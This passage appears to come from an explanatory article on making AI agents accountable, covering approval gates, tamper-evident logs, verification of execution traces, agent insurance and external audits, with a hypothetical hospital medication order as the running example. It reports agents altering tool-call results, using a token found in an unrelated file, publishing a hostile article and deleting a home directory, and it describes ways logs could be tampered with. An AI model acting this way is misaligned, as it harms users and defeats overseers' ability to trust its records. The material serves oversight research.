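Zabolotnii compared the rules using coding agents rather than medical ones. The 174 constructed cases are proposed file changes, of which 87 are harmless and 87 contain a planted fault. Of the faulty changes, 63 should be blocked (for example, a write outside the permitted folder) and 24 should go to a reviewer (for example, a change that silences a test).

| Rule | Admitted, of 63 to block | Admitted, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
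|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, published settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first run, the contract admitted seven of the 24 review cases. Zabolotnii then improved the detector behind that gate and ran the same cases again, so the contract's zeros are partly due to that fix.

With the best settings, the score rule made the same decision as the contract in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens, assuming that the signals are yes-or-no, the weights and threshold are positive, and each signal occurs alone in at least one case. The two rules then agree on every case exactly when

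τ ≤ min *w*ᵢ

because any single signal is then enough to reach the threshold. With the weights above, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower. The contract's advantage is therefore that nobody can choose weights that let one condition make up for another. It does not detect any additional faults.

OpenAI's Codex wrote a second set of 124 cases from the stated policy, without access to the gates or the earlier cases. The contract and the tuned score rule admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes. Zabolotnii examined each one and found that two came from a flaw in the test setup, 11 contained placeholder passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six were of a kind that the detectors were never meant to catch. That leaves 16 misses in 62 cases, or 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 38%. In several of these misses, the detector did not find real-looking passwords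 inside connection addresses.

The disputed order could have passed in the same way. Suppose the hospital's context gate checked only whether the agent had read the list that morning. The agent had read it at 09:00, so every gate passed and the contract released the order.

### No reviewer means waiting

Suppose the hospital did require a clinician to review each order within 15 minutes, but every clinician was busy with an emergency. Under the contract, the order waits or stops, and the lack of an answer never counts as approval, even after the deadline.

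An approval lapses if the relevant data change, as a customer's confirmation does in LeanGuard. A clinician's approval of the ibuprofen at 09:15 would have lapsed when the new list arrived at 09:20, but the clinician going home would not have ended it.

Zabolotnii tested these rules on 18 scripted sequences, and the full contract gave the expected result in all of them. A variant that kept verifications and approvals after something changed gave the expected result in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available did so in 16. Zabolotnii also wrote the sequences and the expected results, so this mainly shows that the rules are consistent. In another test, on invented software approvals, the contract did no better than a separately written workflow with the same features. No request in that test had to wait for a missing reviewer.

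Zabolotnii acknowledges that waiting can itself harm a patient. For example, a patient may be able to tolerate a late painkiller but not a late antibiotic. The contract therefore has to name someone responsible for a safe fallback, although it cannot provide the fallback itself.

### A chain of three entries

When the patient complains, the dispute is about what the log shows. The company keeps the log and could help its own case by changing one timestamp. If the time of the ibuprofen order were changed to 09:15, the agent would appear to have placed it while version 7 of the list was still current.

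A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, use the form

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*e*ₙ))

where *e*ₙ is entry *n*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. A toy version shows the effect. Represent each entry by its time, start from *h*₀ = 5, and let *h*ₙ be the last three digits of 31 × *h*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ. (A real hash covers the whole text of the entry and is far harder to forge.)

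| Entry | Original time | Original code | Altered time | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads list, version 7 | 900 | 055 | 900 | 055 |
| 2. Agent orders ibuprofen | 940 | 645 | 915 | 620 |
| 3. Pharmacy accepts the order | 941 | 936 | 941 | 161 |

The company altered only the second entry, but the last code changed from 936 to 161. If the hospital received code 936 when the pharmacy accepted the order, the hospital can prove that the company later changed the log. Without that outside copy, the company could recalculate all the codes and present the altered chain as the original.

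A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. The investigation found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If a log records an altered result, the hash chain will preserve it.

The chain also does not show that the log is complete. If the agent had received a notice at 09:25 that the list had changed, and the software had never recorded it, the other three entries would still have exactly the codes in the table, and every calculation would be correct.

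### Two fuller kinds of record

To prove that a chain of 10,000 entries contains a particular early one, the company would have to supply a hash for every later entry, or about 320 kilobytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a more compact structure called a Merkle tree. Its software, PunkGo, hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one entry among 10,000 needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. An auditor could check the ibuprofen order without receiving any other patient's entries.

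PunkGo is meant for people who run agents on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log. Zhang argues that these users have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what their agents did. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action. When Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, the entry no longer matched the tree.

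PunkGo stores what an agent reports having done but does not check whether it happened. It also leaves out refused actions by default, so an agent could try ten times to order a forbidden drug without leaving an entry. Someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree undetected, unless an outsider already had the final code.

A log that nobody can change also conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries under a separate key and destroying the key on request, but PunkGo does not do this yet.

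Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, add permission to the record. Their software accepts a trace only if it passes five checks:

1. The run began with an authorisation under a contract that was valid at the time.
2. Every action with an outside effect has its own approval, and the approval covers that action.
3. No lasting effect follows from a refusal.
4. The signatures and the hashes that link the entries are intact.
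5. The model version, policy and saved inputs match those on record for each step.

The saved inputs would include version 7 of the medication list, so a reviewer could replay the agent's steps with the information it had.

Rhodes and Kang make missing entries less likely by restricting access. Only one component has the credentials to change anything, and it must get a signed receipt from the recorder before each change. A change can then go unrecorded only if something else obtains those credentials. This is a real risk, since the PocketOS agent found a usable token in an unrelated file.

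The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This lengthened a minimal run by 65.9% but a batch of 50 parallel runs by only 4.4%. A compressed trace of eight events took 1.1 kilobytes, though saved inputs may add ten to a hundred times as much. The prototype rejected every tampered trace in 10,000 trials of each attack. Its design guarantees this result if the attacker cannot forge signatures or break the hash function.

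A trace can pass all five checks and still record a harmful order. If the hospital's contract accepts any list read that morning, the ibuprofen order was authorised. The records help to locate the fault, although the law and the parties' agreements decide who is liable:

| What the records show | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The policy required the newest list, and the gate let version 7 through | Whoever built or ran the gate |
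| The policy accepted any list read that morning | Whoever wrote and approved the policy |
| The agent used version 8, but nobody had entered the warfarin | Whoever maintained the list |
| The log contains no reading of the list | The agent's supplier, or whoever set up the recording |

### Whether the tested agent was the one running

The company may reply that the agent passed the hospital's acceptance tests in October and always reread the list before ordering. This helps its case only if the same agent was running on the day of the order. Someone might have switched to a cheaper model since October, or deleted the instruction to reread the list, without changing any program code.

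In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) calls the missing condition behavioural continuity. It requires the running system to have the same full configuration as the one evaluated, including the source code, model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval settings and runtime settings. Some parts have to differ, because the tests presumably used invented patients and the live system does not. The hospital and the company therefore have to agree in advance which parts must match.

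Azarang adds three conditions. The software package must be the same one (artifact continuity), the test results must come from this configuration and not an earlier one (evidence continuity), and the approver must have been entitled to approve this configuration after the evidence was available (authority continuity). If the hospital approved the October version and the company changed the instructions in November, the package might still match while the other two conditions failed.

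A hash of the configuration would make the comparison simple, because deleting even one instruction would change the hash. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running models and agents, and found none that records such a hash by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 keep numbered versions. A version number is weaker evidence than a hash because it can stay the same when the configuration changes. On Vercel, for example, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new deployment.

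Language models graded the documentation twice under Azarang's direction, the second time without seeing the first grades. The count was also zero using the second grades alone. However, platforms may record more than they document, and several were changing their practices during the survey.

### Payment from a reserve

Even with good records, the hospital may recover little. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. They propose verifiable agent insurance, in which the agent's supplier sets money aside in advance. The insurance pays when recorded conduct breaks a promise, so nobody has to settle who was at fault.

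Suppose the company promises that its agent will never submit an order unless it has read the current version of the medication list. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The company registers the promise as a formal rule, with a fixed payout, and deposits a reserve. A program on a public blockchain holds the money, and the company cannot change the promise afterwards.
2. After each entry in the log, the recording software sends the hospital a signed checkpoint, which contains the number of entries so far and the latest hash.
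3. The hospital files a claim with its newest checkpoint and pays a bond, which discourages unfounded claims.
4. The company has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier. The verifier compares it with the hashes and then applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the hospital receives the payout and its bond. If not, the company keeps the bond.

A missing or altered trace counts against the company and entitles the hospital to the same payout as a proven violation. Usually, it is the customer who suffers if the supplier loses the log. Under this rule, a payout alone does not prove that the agent did anything wrong.

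Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims on a live blockchain, with payouts far below one cent. The verifier rejected the six claims about permitted actions, while all eight about forbidden actions or altered evidence succeeded.

For the other two, the agent made a forbidden change and the supplier deleted the entry before committing any hash to the blockchain. The claim failed without a signed checkpoint, because the remaining trace looked clean, but succeeded with one, because the trace no longer matched it. The hospital's copy of the latest hash would decide the case. To stop a supplier from running a tool call without recording it, the software also signs a notice of each call and waits for the customer's system to store the notice before running the call.

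### How many violations the insurance detects

Hua and colleagues also ran the rules on traces from three benchmarks. They first used the records the test software already produced, then added structured records, such as an entry showing that the user had approved one exact action.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, existing records | Detected, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
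| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 427 | 93% | Not repeated |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplies 60% of the violations. Its attacks mostly send money or data to a forbidden recipient, which a list of permitted recipients easily catches. The customer-service result is probably a better guide to how checks would perform in a hospital, where a rule may depend on what somebody said. Structured records more than tripled the share of violations detected in customer service, but catching many of the rest required judging whether the agent's statements to the customer came from the customer or a tool.

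The rules also raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with structured records. Each false alarm could cost the supplier a payout. Most of these alarms occurred because a user had authorised a recipient in an ordinary sentence, which the rule could not use. Three language models supplied the reference labels for the last two benchmarks. They agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled runs in τ³-bench and 24 of 30 in ClawsBench, so the detection rates are approximate.

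### What the money does not cover

The scheme works only for promises that a program can check. Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents and found one that the scheme could not cover at all, in which an agent published a hostile article about a software maintainer. No formula can determine whether an article is defamatory. The scheme would cover others only in part. For example, when one agent ran a command that deleted a user's home directory, a promise could have required approval of that exact command but could not have established which files the command would delete.

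Suppliers can also abuse the reserve. A company that knows how to make its agent break a promise could do so in its own sessions, claim the payouts, and empty the reserve before real customers file claims. Inspecting the reserve in advance doesn't protect customers from this. A customer may also provoke a violation on purpose and still be paid. Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should follow its rules even under attack.

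The payout is a fixed sum that may not match the loss. It goes to the registered user, here the hospital, rather than to the patient who bled. The patient would still have to bring an ordinary claim, although the verified trace could be useful evidence.

### What outside auditors could learn

An investigator who starts only after harm has occurred will miss faults that have not yet hurt anyone, but outside auditors can look for them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six US companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce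 controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines don't cover the records they will receive either.

With a tamper-evident log, an auditor could check individual orders instead of relying on the company's summary. If the medication company gives the auditor the final hash of a year's log before the auditor chooses which orders to examine, it cannot later replace an awkward entry in the sample undetected. If the auditor then draws 300 orders at random and finds no violations, a violation rate above about 1% is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a year with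 100,000 orders, there could still be about 1,000 violations.

The sample can't include orders that the software never logged. To look for those, the auditor needs a second source that the company does not control, such as the pharmacy's own list of orders received. If the pharmacy has 412 orders for one day and the log has 411, at least one entry is missing. The auditor can likewise use the hospital's database to check whether version 7 was current at the time recorded in the log. There may be no such source for an agent that works through general commands on a company's own servers, and the log may contain only the text of a command, not all of its effects.

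Public records would usually contain too little information for this kind of work. Azarang examined 15 public software projects that had adopted signed statements about the origin of their releases. Seven published only source code, so an outsider had no finished package to compare with the statement. An outsider could check seven of the others, and five passed.

A hired auditor can ask for information the public does not get, including the full configuration of the model under test. But unless the company also records a hash of the configuration it uses to serve customers, the auditor cannot confirm that the two match. The auditor's report would then describe only the system provided for the audit, and the company could change the live system soon afterwards.
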